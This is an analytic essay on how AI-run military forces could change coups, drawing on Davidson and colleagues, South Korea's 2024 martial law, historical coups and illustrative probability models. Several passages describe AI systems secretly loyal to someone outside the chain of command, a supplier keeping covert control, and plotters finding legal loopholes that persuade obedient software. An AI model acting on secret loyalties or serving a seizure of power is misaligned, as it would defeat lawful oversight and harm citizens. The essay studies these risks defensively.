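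Davidson and colleagues consider AI that is better than the best human experts at weapons design and strategic planning, and that can control robots able to replace soldiers entirely. A leader could openly demand that such systems be loyal only to that leader. Davidson and colleagues add that some systems might be secretly loyal to someone outside the chain of command. A person far better at hacking than everyone else might also take over the state's machines.

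### An army that never refuses

Tom Malinowski had already made this argument in a 2012 article for Human Rights Watch, which called for a treaty against offensive weapons that kill without human intervention. He asked readers to imagine President Bashar al-Assad, then in the second year of Syria's civil war, with drones that hunted protest leaders or fired on any gathering of more than five people. Assad would have "an army that will never refuse an order", he wrote, which no dictator had ever had. Malinowski argued that revulsion, loyalty to their community and fear of punishment limit what human soldiers will do. He listed rulers and plotters whose troops would not fire on their own people: the Soviet plotters of 1991, Milosevic in Serbia, Mubarak in Egypt and Ben Ali in Tunisia.

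The Soviet example is doubtful, because the plotters called off the assault on the parliament before any soldier had to refuse it. They feared a refusal, which is enough for Singh's theory, but we learn little from that about the soldiers' consciences. Assad's own army is also a difficult example. It fought on for twelve more years, and most of it gave up only in December 2024, as rebels advanced on Damascus. Soldiers may well stop obeying eventually, but a ruler can have many people killed before they do.

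Christof Heyns, then the United Nations special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, warned in April 2013 that states could use autonomous robots to suppress domestic enemies and demonstrations. He repeated a remark from earlier writing on the subject that "robots do not question their commanders or stage coups d'état". Heyns meant this as a warning, but it could appeal to a president who fears his own colonels. Unquestioning robots help a president who wants to overthrow the constitution. Robots that do not stage coups also protect a president from officers who want to overthrow him, which is a much more common situation in the historical lists of coups.

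Malinowski and Heyns were thinking mainly of governments already in power. Davidson and colleagues extend the idea to people who do not yet rule, such as generals and the heads of AI companies, and to established democracies.

### If Singh is wrong

Scholars of coups disagree about whether expectations decide the outcome, and the evidence is mixed. The argument about automation requires only the weaker claim that plotters have so far depended on the willingness of armed people, which holds under all three explanations. If Luttwak is right that the better-placed force wins, someone with a large and obedient automated force is very likely to be better placed. If the election explanation is right, plotters need officers who share their cause, but they would not need to win over machines, which have no causes of their own.

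Singh's theory does raise a problem for a different part of the argument. Davidson and colleagues say that the danger can arise before an army is fully automated, because a few battalions have been enough in the past when they could keep the others from intervening. But keeping the others from intervening requires coordination. Suppose that a tenth of an army consists of machines loyal to a plotter and the rest of soldiers. The soldiers must still decide which side to join, and each still wants to know what his colleagues will do. The plotter has the advantage of a core that is certain to follow him, whereas plotters in 1967 and 1981 had to hope that their few dozen or few hundred men would not lose their nerve. But he still has to persuade the other soldiers. The claim that he need not persuade anyone holds only if machines make up nearly the whole force, or if the rest of the force will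 not act.

### South Korea, 3 December 2024

The best recent evidence about soldiers who can refuse comes from a self-coup. On the night of 3 December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent soldiers and police to the National Assembly, where the opposition had a majority. He ordered the troops to drag lawmakers out. According to Just Security, enough lawmakers got in to pass a resolution demanding an end to martial law within two and a half hours of the declaration. Yoon lifted martial law about six hours after declaring it. The political scientists John Chin and Joe Wright added the event to their database of coup attempts, according to Diritti Comparati's *Failed Self-Coup Attempt in South Korea*.

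According to I-CONnect, a blog on constitutional law, soldiers and police carried out President Yoon's martial law orders half-heartedly, and some actively resisted. Lieutenant Colonel Kim Hyung-ki did little to carry out an order to remove lawmakers and disperse the crowd. The Asia Business Daily's *It Is President Yoon Who Must Face the Reality of Martial Law* describes elite troops walking where they should have run and holding back from physical confrontation. The soldiers were heavily armed but fired no shots at citizens.

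Their commanders had obeyed. In September 2026 a Seoul court sentenced five of them to between nine and 18 years in prison for sending troops to the Assembly and the National Election Commission and for organising teams to arrest politicians (The Korea Times, *Ex-military commanders get severe prison terms for martial law roles*, 2026). The order therefore failed below the commanders, among the people whom an automated force would replace. With machines that followed orders, the five commanders might have emptied the chamber before the vote.

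Luttwak's explanation would allow a rival account, that the soldiers failed because the crowd stopped them, but we cannot separate the crowd's obstruction from the soldiers' reluctance to use force. Lawmakers and citizens barricaded the entrances, and people outside blocked military vehicles or lay down under buses carrying troops. A man lying under a bus stops it only if the driver will not run him over, and armed soldiers can clear a doorway quickly if they are ready to shoot the people in it. The obstruction worked because the soldiers were reluctant, and it gave their reluctance time to have an effect. With an automated force that lacked this reluctance, both would have been weaker.

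Kim's testimony bears on why people refuse. He told the impeachment trial that soldiers owe obedience only when their mission is to defend the nation and its people. Hong Jang-won, the deputy head of the intelligence service, did not carry out an order that Yoon gave him by telephone to help with the arrests, because it did not make sense to him. These are reasons of conviction and judgment, so they support the election explanation better than Singh's. (Kim was speaking after Yoon had failed, though, and an officer who had merely been waiting to see who would win would hardly have said so.)

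The slow walking is more ambiguous. A soldier who walks slowly to the Assembly has not disobeyed if the president wins and has hurt nobody if the president loses, so walking slowly is sensible for someone who does not yet know what everyone else will do. The soldiers may also have acted out of conscience.

South Korean soldiers carried out their orders more readily in 1980 than in 2024. In the early hours of 18 May 1980, during General Chun Doo-hwan's seizure of power, 98 soldiers occupied the same National Assembly building, fewer than Yoon sent in 2024, according to The Asia Business Daily. In the city of Gwangju that month, soldiers shot and killed many protesters. Any of these soldiers could in principle have refused, but Chun's faction had already beaten its rivals inside the army the previous December, so a soldier who refused in May could expect to be alone. In 2024, a soldier who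 refused could expect support from the parliament, the courts and much of the public.

Soldiers in a human army can always refuse orders, but how much this limits a leader varies greatly by country and decade. Automation would remove a strong protection in today's South Korea and a much weaker one in the South Korea of 1980. Davidson nevertheless told AXRP that he worries most about countries that are already fairly autocratic, such as China and Russia. Their leaders face few remaining checks and could introduce obedient systems without much resistance.

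Powell and Thyne leave self-coups out of their list of coups, so the familiar success rate of one half does not cover attempts like Yoon's in South Korea. Davidson thinks AI makes self-coups, which he calls executive coups, considerably more plausible, but there is no historical success rate to apply to them.

### Would armed forces accept singular loyalty?

For an automated force to answer to one person, its designers must solve the alignment problem, which is how to make AI reliably do what a person wants. Daniel Filan, host of the AXRP podcast, pointed out that research meant to make AI safe would therefore also make a loyal robot army possible. Davidson replied that a president who wrongly believed he had solved the problem could still stage the coup. The machines might then replace him, but the country would be no better off.

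The technology is not enough, since someone must also want such a force and someone must approve it. Davidson and colleagues describe a mundane way this could happen, and do not expect a general to ask for an army that will break the law. Developers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, without specifying which takes priority when the two conflict. This is close to Davidson's story of a president who insists on obedience during a crisis. The robots then have singular loyalty in some situations, even though nobody explicitly approved it.

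Existing practice makes this more likely. Military AI today follows instructions, and the human operator is responsible for their legality. If an army removes the operator and changes nothing else, it also removes the legal check.

An arms race pushes each side to automate for fear that the other will do so first, and Davidson and colleagues expect people to dismiss warnings about coups as theoretical. Competition also gives armies a reason not to depend on one person's orders, because a force that waits for them is useless when an enemy kills, cuts off or impersonates that person. Commanders in wartime therefore want to delegate. But an army can delegate daily decisions to hundreds of officers and still build its machines to obey the president over them, so the need to delegate doesn't prevent one person from having the power to override everyone else.

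Legal control is a better safeguard, but South Korea's experience shows that it can be slow. *South Korea's Presidential Impeachment Decision Is Worth Reading*, by the judge Eungi Hong, recounts how the Constitutional Court unanimously removed Yoon from office 111 days after it received the case. Yoon had argued that martial law was a political question no court could review, and that he had meant it only as a warning. The court answered that a president may declare martial law only in an actual crisis that the police cannot manage, and never as a warning. Machines that followed the law would have needed to reach the same conclusion before midnight. They probably could have, because the country was plainly not at war. They would have much more difficulty if a president could point to a real border clash or riot.

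Courts also deter the people who give orders. A South Korean officer who remembers the prison terms of 2026 has a good reason to refuse the next president who tries. Machines can't be deterred this way, so if they replace soldiers, deterrence has to work on the few people at the top. A commander is traditionally responsible for a subordinate's crime if he knew or should have known about it, but Heyns noted in 2013 that it is unclear whether this rule can cover a commander who does not understand his robots' programming. The remedies he raised included naming the responsible person in advance and installing recording devices, with a compulsory review of the footage after every killing. Such records would show who had ordered machines into a parliament, but they would deter only a plotter who thought he might lose.

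The number of suppliers also matters. Davidson argued on AXRP that arms manufacturers have not staged coups because they needed soldiers to use their weapons and no one company made everything an army used. AI could remove both obstacles, since a company whose software runs the weapons does not need soldiers, and very few companies can make the best AI. By April 2025, only Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had ever led a widely used test of scientific reasoning, and the same three still made the strongest public models in late 2026. Davidson and colleagues therefore recommend that armed forces use AI from several independent developers.

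That would guard fairly well against a disloyal supplier. Davidson doubts that a company could keep secret control of a whole army. He expects hundreds of specialised systems to run hundreds of kinds of equipment, with military security staff looking for this sort of interference, and thinks the task might prove impossible. A president would not have the same problem, because he can openly write the same rule of obedience into every supplier's contract. Buying from ten companies would then be no safer than buying from one.

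Singular loyalty is therefore most likely where the person who wants it already has a legal claim to command. That makes the third step of the argument plausible for presidents, less plausible for companies, and least plausible for colonels, who have no say in what the machines obey. A determined leader could remove many safeguards, but Davidson and colleagues hope they will still work because many plotters are opportunists. A president who does not already have an army that will obey him in anything may never seriously consider a coup.

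### Officials, workers and foreign states

A leader who commands every weapon in the country still needs the country to function. In March 1920, rebel troops took Berlin for Wolfgang Kapp, a right-wing German official. A general strike helped to end his government within four days, as did many civil servants who refused to work for him. Davidson gave another example on AXRP, a military government in Ghana that became so unpopular in so many parts of society that it handed back power.

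Yoon's attempt also ran into this difficulty. He had a list of politicians to arrest, but somebody had to find them first. He telephoned Hong Jang-won at the intelligence service for help finding them, but Hong did not help. Even perfectly obedient robots outside the Assembly would have needed to know where to go. If soldiers cease to matter, the coordination game may move to officials, police, engineers and workers, who also wonder what their colleagues will do.

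An obedient army would change that game, though. Suppose two senior officials must each decide whether to keep working for a president who has just dissolved the parliament. If both refuse, the president has to back down and each official gets 3. An official who keeps working gets 2, whatever the other does. An official who refuses alone loses his job and gets 0. This is the stag hunt from the officers' case, and each official refuses only if he thinks the other is more than 2/3 likely to refuse. Now suppose the president has machines that are sure to arrest anyone who refuses alone, and an arrested official gets −4. Each official will then refuse only if he thinks the other is more than 6/7 likely to refuse, about 86 percent. The officials can still defeat the president together, but they need to be much surer of one another first.

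In reply, Davidson told AXRP that if AI is powerful enough, a ruler might replace the uncooperative parts of society too. He and his colleagues write that strikes could lose their effect once AI can do the strikers' work. Leaders could also use AI systems in place of civil servants who delay carrying out orders, including in bodies such as electoral commissions, which exist partly to restrain the government. A president with obedient AI systems already inside South Korea's electoral commission would not have needed to send troops there, as Yoon did. Eventually, the ruler could even replace the supporters who helped him take power.

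This argument has some gaps. Replacing an army, a police force, a civil service and a workforce takes four separate programmes, and people have to carry out each of them. If competition between states drives automation, armies may be automated well before tax offices and power stations. A plotter could have all the force he wanted and still depend on millions of people for some years. He could threaten them, but a frightened workforce is slower and less reliable than a willing one.

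Engineers can act earlier, before the machines are deployed. Davidson accepted on the AXRP podcast that the people who buy the machines and set up their software would be better placed than admirals to give the machines different loyalties. Engineers also face a coordination game, because one who objects is easier to dismiss than a whole department.

It is harder for automation to remove the need for foreign states to accept a coup, because the plotter does not govern them. Nigerian aircraft and troops helped Benin's government resist a coup in December 2025, and France reversed the Gabonese coup of 1964. Davidson and colleagues address this objection only for the country that leads the world in AI, whose new ruler might come to dominate every other state. A plotter in a small country would probably use imported machines, which would give the exporter some influence over the coup. Davidson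 discussed selling such countries only AI that refuses to help with a coup, but he thought this would work only until China sold autocracies an alternative.

### Coups that win by bluff

The same facts about machines can also be used to argue the opposite, that automation ends the small coup. Small groups have overthrown governments by convincing uncommitted officers that the outcome was already settled. This would not work on machines that obey only their lawful commander, because their obedience does not depend on who seems to be winning.

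Rawlings's name won over the soldiers at Burma Camp in 1981. An automated garrison would have kept guarding the airport, the army headquarters and the radio station regardless of his name, and the plotters could not have taken them with their three armoured cars.

A few such machines could protect a mostly human army. In the ten-commander example, a lone rebel's false claim that two units had risen set off a general revolt. Suppose machines that never change sides replace the two commanders who believed him first. The next commander stays loyal, because he would join only after three units had risen and has heard of only two. The revolt ends with one rebel, although eight of the ten commanders are human. A false claim that more units had risen could still spread the revolt among the human commanders, but the machines would go on defending the government.

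Davidson and colleagues unintentionally lend some support to this view when they list reasons why larger forces have failed to intervene against small coups: fear of bloodshed, intimidation of key people, political pressure, real or apparent popular support, confusion and inertia. Nearly all of these are human weaknesses. Machines with orders to defend the government would not hesitate to fire on soldiers from their own side or wait to see what a neighbouring unit did. They also would not resent their pay or budgets, as the Ghanaian officers who joined Acheampong in 1972 did.

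The opposite argument relies more on Singh than Davidson's does. If small coups win by bluff, machines that ignore bluffs will stop them. But if they win by capturing the president before anyone can react, as the Gabonese soldiers did for a day or two, an automated garrison that ignores the plotters' radio broadcasts is less help. It would have to be in the palace and keep following its orders while the plotters held the person who gave them.

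An automated force also defends bad governments as firmly as good ones. In Madagascar in 2025, the gendarmes stopped policing protests a day after an elite unit changed sides. Machines would have kept policing them. If both sides had forces that neither changed sides nor dreaded killing each other, the stronger would have to win by fighting. Luttwak's explanation would fit such coups well, though it fits human coups rather poorly.

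Both arguments can be right, because they can apply to different people. A president, or a general who commands the machines, gains a force he does not have to persuade, while a colonel or a sergeant faces one he cannot persuade. The arguments conflict only when it is unclear who is in command, and in that case the claim that nobody can win the machines over is weakest.

Machines that judge whether an order is legal have to evaluate arguments about legality. Davidson and colleagues expect plotters to offer legal and moral justifications, as they always have, but to choose the ones that work on software. A system trained to follow the letter of the law might accept a loophole that any sergeant would reject. A leader with better AI than anyone else could use it to search for such a loophole, and machines trained to obey him might be especially likely to accept it. Plotters have to win over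 soldiers one garrison at a time, but if every machine runs the same software, an argument that works on one will work on all of them.

Partial automation could also make bluffing easier. Davidson and colleagues imagine an army in which most officers rely on the same AI adviser, which plotters use to tell them all at once that the coup has broad support and is already over. This would be more effective than Kotoka's broadcast because each officer would hear it from a source he trusted and would know that his colleagues were hearing it too.

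Defenders do gain one advantage when machines replace soldiers, because they can test the machines in advance. Davidson and colleagues recommend an enormous effort, before anybody relies on a system, to find the cases in which it would misjudge its duty, including absurd and improbable ones. No government can find out how its colonels will behave in a coup until one happens, but it could give a machine the same false order ten thousand times before buying it. A president planning a self-coup could run the same tests to find out which illegal orders his machines would obey.

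## How success rates would change under different kinds of automation

If machines protect governments from colonels but also obey presidents who want to break the law, coups by officers will become harder and coups by presidents easier. A single success rate would not show this, because automation can change how many people attempt a coup, how likely each attempt is to succeed, and who the plotters are.

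### Attempts, successes and plotters

The overall success rate can change a lot just because different people attempt coups. In the list that Albrecht and colleagues compiled, elite officers succeeded in 76 percent of their 191 attempts and combat officers in 29 percent of their 286. Suppose that machines guard every palace and some combat officers stop attempting coups, while elite officers make as many attempts as before. The table keeps both groups' historical success rates and changes only the number of attempts by combat officers.

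| Combat officers' attempts that no longer happen | Attempts | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 477 | 229 | 48% |
| Half | 334 | 188 | 56% |
| Nine in ten | 220 | 154 | 70% |
| All | 191 | 146 | 76% |

In the last row, 83 governments that actually fell would have survived, yet the success rate is 28 points higher. Anyone who looked only at the success rate would conclude that governments had become easier to overthrow.

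The success rate could also fall. If combat officers kept attempting coups but succeeded only 5 percent of the time, about 160 of 477 attempts would succeed, or 34 percent. The same machines could therefore produce a success rate of 76 percent if combat officers stopped trying, or 34 percent if they continued.

The mix of plotters also changes without automation. Combat officers made 36 of the 54 attempts between 2000 and 2017, or two thirds, compared with 60 percent over the whole period since 1950. At each group's historical success rate, the more recent mix would succeed about 45 percent of the time. Automation may also add plotters who fit neither group, such as an executive whose company runs the army's software, and there is no historical rate for them.

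Nobody has recorded a coup with an automated force, so the numbers in the four cases below are illustrations. They help show which assumptions matter most.

### Outsiders attack a government that has a machine guard

In Tyson and Smith's model, a government's strength depends partly on the active support of its defenders, who support it less when they expect it to fall. If machines that obeyed only the government replaced those defenders, that part of its strength would be fixed regardless of expectations.

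Suppose every government has a condition between 0 and 1, where higher is better. Without help, it can withstand a rebellion by a share of its opponents equal to its condition minus 0.25, so a government at 0.65 survives if fewer than 40 percent rebel. If all its human defenders stood firm, that share would rise by 0.5. Opponents rebel, and defenders desert, when they think the government is more likely to fall than to survive. Public reports of a government's condition have a typical error of about 0.3, and each person's own estimate has a typical error of 0.1.

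If public reports put the government's condition at 0.5, the tipping point is also 0.5. At that point, half of the opponents rebel and half of the defenders desert. The government's strength is 0.25 of its own plus 0.25 from its defenders, which equals the rebellion's 0.5. Suppose a large protest then lowers the public estimate to 0.4.

| What defends the government | Tipping point before the protest | Tipping point after the protest |
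|---|---|---|
| People who add 0.5 if they all stand firm | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| Machines that always add 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| Machines that always add 0.5 | 0.09 | 0.15 |

If outsiders attack governments equally often at every condition from 0 to 1, the success rate equals the tipping point. Before the protest, coups succeed half the time against both the human defenders and the weaker machines. After it, they succeed 65 percent of the time against the human defenders and 57 percent against the machines.

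Human defenders make public news more damaging to a government because they and its opponents react to each other. Tyson and Smith prove that, in their model, defenders' need to coordinate with one another always magnifies the effect of public news. They also conclude that an analyst who has measured a government's strength correctly will still go wrong by ignoring where that strength comes from. A machine guard removes the magnification, so a plotter's broadcast would do less damage even if the government were no stronger than before.

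The larger effect is in the last row of the table, where machines with the same weight as the whole human guard cut the success rate from 50 percent to 9 percent because none of them desert. In Tyson and Smith's model, some governments fall only because their defenders don't stay together. In this example, governments between 0.25 and 0.5 could have withstood a rebellion by half of their opponents if every defender had stayed.

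However, the machines' contribution is fixed only as long as the right person commands them. If the plotters capture that person, or his lawful successor is one of them, the whole guard changes sides at once. With 0.5 working against it, every government from 0 to 1 in the example falls. If this happens in a share *c* of attempts, the success rate is

*c* + (1 − *c*) × 0.09.

This equals 50 percent when *c* is about 0.45, so the machine guard reduces the success rate only if plotters gain control of it in fewer than 45 percent of attempts. Human guards offer some protection against this because they can ignore a president who is obviously reading a statement at gunpoint. A guard that obeys one person also gives plotters more reason to go after that person, so capture would probably be more frequent than it has been historically.

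### A leader turns the machines on the constitution

Scholars have begun to count self-coups separately from other coups. John Chin and Joe Wright, writing in Asia Times in December 2024, counted 46 self-coups by democratically elected leaders since 1945, more than four in five of which succeeded. The dissertation *Leadership Transitions and Survival* lists 83 self-coups under all kinds of government between 1945 and 2023, of which 64 (77 percent) succeeded.

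These counts depend heavily on the definition. The dissertation covers leaders who use unconstitutional means to stay in office beyond their terms. *Power Grabs from the Top* (Goldsmith 2024) includes any rapid and illegitimate move by a sitting leader to keep or extend power. It lists 147 self-coups between 1950 and 2022, plus 90 incidents that met only some of its criteria. Still, both available success rates are close to 80 percent, so automation could raise them by at most about 20 percentage points.

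Replacing soldiers with obedient machines might help many more self-coups succeed. Chin and Wright say most failed self-coups fail because military and party elites defect. Suppose that 80 of 100 self-coups succeed and that soldiers' defections cause 12 of the 20 failures. If obedient machines had prevented those defections, 92 would have succeeded. The other eight leaders would still have failed, because machines would not keep their political allies loyal. In South Korea, 18 members of Yoon's own party voted with the opposition to end martial law.

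The number of attempts could change much more than the success rate. Suppose that 100 leaders want to rule without a parliament, and that their chances of success are spread evenly from 0 to 100 percent. Each would lose as much by failing as he would gain by succeeding, so by the launch rule he acts only if his chance is above 50 percent. Fifty leaders act, and on average 75 percent of them succeed. Now suppose every leader gets a machine force that halves his risk of failure. A leader who had no chance now has a 50 percent chance, and one who had a 50 percent chance now has a 75 percent chance. All 100 leaders act, and on average 75 percent of them succeed. The success rate is the same, but the numbers of attempts and successes have both doubled.

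Much of the effect of soldiers' unwillingness is probably to deter leaders from attempting self-coups at all. According to the German research institute GIGA, scholars agree that a self-coup succeeds only with at least the tacit support of the security forces. A leader who knows he lacks this support will usually not try, and such cases go unrecorded. He also risks losing office. Chin and Wright found only one leader, Joaquín Balaguer of the Dominican Republic, who stayed in office for more than a year after a failed self-coup.

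Doubling is probably too high, because many self-coups need little armed force. Chin and Wright found that only a quarter of the attempts in democracies involved an emergency declaration, and that attacks on the opposition and interference in elections were much more common. If machines helped only half of the 100 leaders, 75 would act instead of 100. Self-coups were also becoming more common before anybody had an automated army. A third of those Chin and Wright counted happened in the last ten years, so a further rise would be weak evidence that machines caused it.

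### Three people must authorise the force

Suppose that a plotter can use an automated force only if enough of three approvers agree, and that each agrees independently with probability 0.5. If all three must agree, the plotter gets approval with probability 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125. If a majority must agree, the probability is 0.5, because all three agree with probability 0.125 and exactly two agree with probability 0.375. If one is enough, the probability is 0.875, because all three refuse with probability 0.125.

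The rule makes no difference if the approvers' beliefs always move together, because they then all agree or all refuse, each with probability 0.5. The middle column below shows the case where they all follow the same news half of the time and decide independently the other half.

| Approvals needed | Independent beliefs | Partly shared beliefs | Identical beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one of three | 0.875 | 0.69 | 0.5 |
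| Two of three | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| All three | 0.125 | 0.31 | 0.5 |

A majority rule looks useless in this table only because each approver is as likely to agree as to refuse. Suppose instead that each approver has a 10 percent chance of wrongly approving a coup and a 10 percent chance of wrongly refusing a lawful order to defend the government. If three approvers decide independently, a majority makes each mistake less than 3 percent of the time. Letting any one of them authorise force would permit 27 percent of coups, and requiring all three would block 27 percent of lawful defences. If their beliefs move together, they make each mistake 10 percent of the time under every rule, the same as a single approver.

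Singh's theory suggests that the approvers' beliefs will often move together. They will know one another, watch the same broadcasts and worry about ending up on the losing side, so plotters who claim to have already won in effect address all three at once. A state that wanted independent decisions would have to keep the approvers apart and hide each one's vote from the others.

Requiring all three approvals also weakens the pressure to follow the others. An approver who dislikes the coup can keep the force out of it by refusing, so he does not have to guess what his colleagues will do. When one approval is enough, his refusal achieves nothing if somebody else has agreed, and he may decide it is safer to agree too. The true figure for unanimous approval is therefore probably below the 0.5 in the last column, unless the plotters are holding all three at gunpoint.

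These are the probabilities that plotters get the force, and the recorded success rate could be quite different. Suppose plotters quietly ask the approvers first, launch only if they have the votes, and always win once they have the force. Out of 1,000 plots with independent approvers, 875 would launch if one approval were enough, 500 under a majority rule and 125 if all three had to agree. The success rate would be 100 percent under all three rules. In practice fewer plots would launch, since any approver the plotters asked could report them.

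### One machine unit among ten

When only part of an army is automated, the human commanders still base their decisions on what the others do. In the stalled ten-commander example, one commander rebels, but the next two are each waiting for two others to rebel, so the revolt ends there. If machines that obey the plotter replace the unit whose commander would have been last to join, two units are in revolt. The two waiting commanders then join, bringing the total to four, and soon everyone else joins too.

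The same thing happens if the machines replace any other commander except the lone rebel. Replacing the rebel would still leave only one unit in revolt. If the army picked the commander to replace at random, a revolt that was certain to fail would succeed nine times out of ten.

A machine unit on the government's side can have nearly as large an effect in the other army, where thresholds run from 0 to 9 and the revolt would otherwise spread to all ten units. Replacing a commander with loyal machines stops the revolt at his threshold, just as arresting him would. If the army chooses which unit to replace at random, the revolt is equally likely to reach any size from 0 to 9 units. Plotters who need six units to win would then succeed four times out of ten instead of always.

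Real armies probably react less sharply than this. In the variant with a little randomness, the stalled revolt restarts by itself more than 70 percent of the time, so the plotter's unit adds less than 30 percentage points to his chance of success. It does save him hours in which loyalists could have organised.

The machines' effect also depends on the kind of cascade. A machine unit adds as much to a defection cascade as a human unit does, but it should add nothing to an informational cascade once the other commanders learn that it was bound to obey the plotter.

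Whoever has authority over the machine unit gets this advantage. In most armies that would be a general or the president, so partial automation would tend to widen the gap between elite and combat officers.

### Fewer attempts or fewer successes

Machine guards would increase the number of failed coups in the data if plotters ignore a government's strength, as Baker and colleagues assume, but reduce the number of attempts if plotters wait for acceptable odds, as Capozza argues.

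If machines raised every government's strength by half a standard deviation, the success rate in the simplest version of Baker and colleagues' model would fall from 45 to about 27 percent, and the 839 attempts in their data would produce about 223 successes instead of 376. If Capozza is right and the success rate stays at 45 percent, the same 223 successes would come from about 500 attempts. The same number of governments would fall in both cases, but the success rate alone would show a large effect in the first and none in the second.

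Capozza's account is more plausible for machines that everyone can see and understand, and less plausible at first, when plotters have no experience of them. Suppose plotters launch when they think their chance of success is 50 percent, but they underestimate the machines and their true chance is 30 percent. The success rate drops to 30 percent. As plotters learn from others' failures, they launch fewer coups and the rate climbs back to 50 percent. The machines are equally effective throughout, but an observer might think that they worked at first and that plotters then found a way to beat them.

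Plotters may also hurry to act before the machines arrive. Suppose a group of colonels has a 40 percent chance of overthrowing the president today but will have only a 10 percent chance once his automated guard is in place. If failure would hurt them as much as success would benefit them, they would normally wait for a 50 percent chance. But in the launch rule, expecting to lose their commands to the machines has the same effect as expecting a purge. If that loss is 0.3 of what they would gain from success, their minimum falls to 35 percent, and they act now. A plan to automate the army could therefore cause a burst of coups with poor odds, followed by a long quiet period.

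A government guarded by machines also has less need to keep its officers happy, and in Tyson and Smith's model it would do better to spend on repression than on rewards. If governments cut officers' rewards, more officers will want a coup even though fewer can win one, so the net effect on the number of attempts is hard to predict.

States whose leaders already fear a coup may automate first. If so, countries with machine guards will have more coups than other countries even if the guards work. Baker and colleagues suspect the same kind of problem in their figures on coup-proofing.

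### Mercenaries and foreign troops

The closest historical equivalents to an automated force are armed groups loyal to someone outside the national officer corps. The French mercenary Bob Denard, for example, took part in four coups in the Comoros, a group of islands off East Africa.

| Date | Who overthrew whom | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| August 1975 | Said Mohamed Jaffar, with Denard, overthrew Ahmed Abdallah | Success |
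| January 1976 | Ali Soilih, with Denard, overthrew Jaffar | Success |
| May 1978 | Denard's mercenaries overthrew Soilih, with money from Abdallah | Success |
| September 1995 | Denard and 33 mercenaries overthrew Said Mohamed Djohar | France reversed it within a week |

Three of the four succeeded, which fits the argument that a leader with an obedient force can ignore the army. But if each attempt in the Comoros had a 50 percent chance, at least three of four would still succeed about 31 percent of the time. The 95 percent confidence interval for the true success rate runs from about 20 to 99 percent. The attempts are also far from independent, since the same man took part in all of them, in the same small country.

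Denard was more like a supplier who controls the weapons and can sell his help to either side than a guard loyal only to the head of state. He helped to overthrow Abdallah in 1975 and to restore him in 1978. He then commanded Abdallah's presidential guard, and the president stayed in office for eleven years until his assassination in November 1989. Denard also sometimes worked with local soldiers. Combo Ayouba, a Comorian officer whom he had trained for the guard, headed the military committee that took over in 1995.

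Coup lists mostly exclude such cases, so they are little help in finding more. Powell and Thyne, for example, rejected 18 events in which foreign governments or mercenaries were the main actors. Adding all 18 back would still give researchers a very small sample from very different countries.

Foreign troops have sometimes ended coups, as in Gabon in 1964. In the Comoros in 1995, France sent 600 troops against about 300 mercenaries and presidential guards, killed four of them and arrested their leader, Bob Denard. Once the foreign troops arrived, what local officers expected of one another mattered much less. A government rescued by foreign troops is like one with a fixed number of machines on its side, except that a foreign government decides each time whether to send the troops. No foreign force reversed the three earlier coups in the Comoros, for example.

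These interventions are even weaker evidence about success rates than their small number suggests, because foreign troops intervene only after somebody has launched a coup. If a foreign garrison usually deters plotters, its main effect does not appear in these cases. A better test would compare the number of coup attempts before and after foreign troops left a country, provided they did not leave because the country had become safer.

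Presidential guards, which Matthews linked to a lower risk of capture, offer a much larger sample. But guards are human and usually come from the same country as the army, so they can change sides, as Niger's did in 2023.
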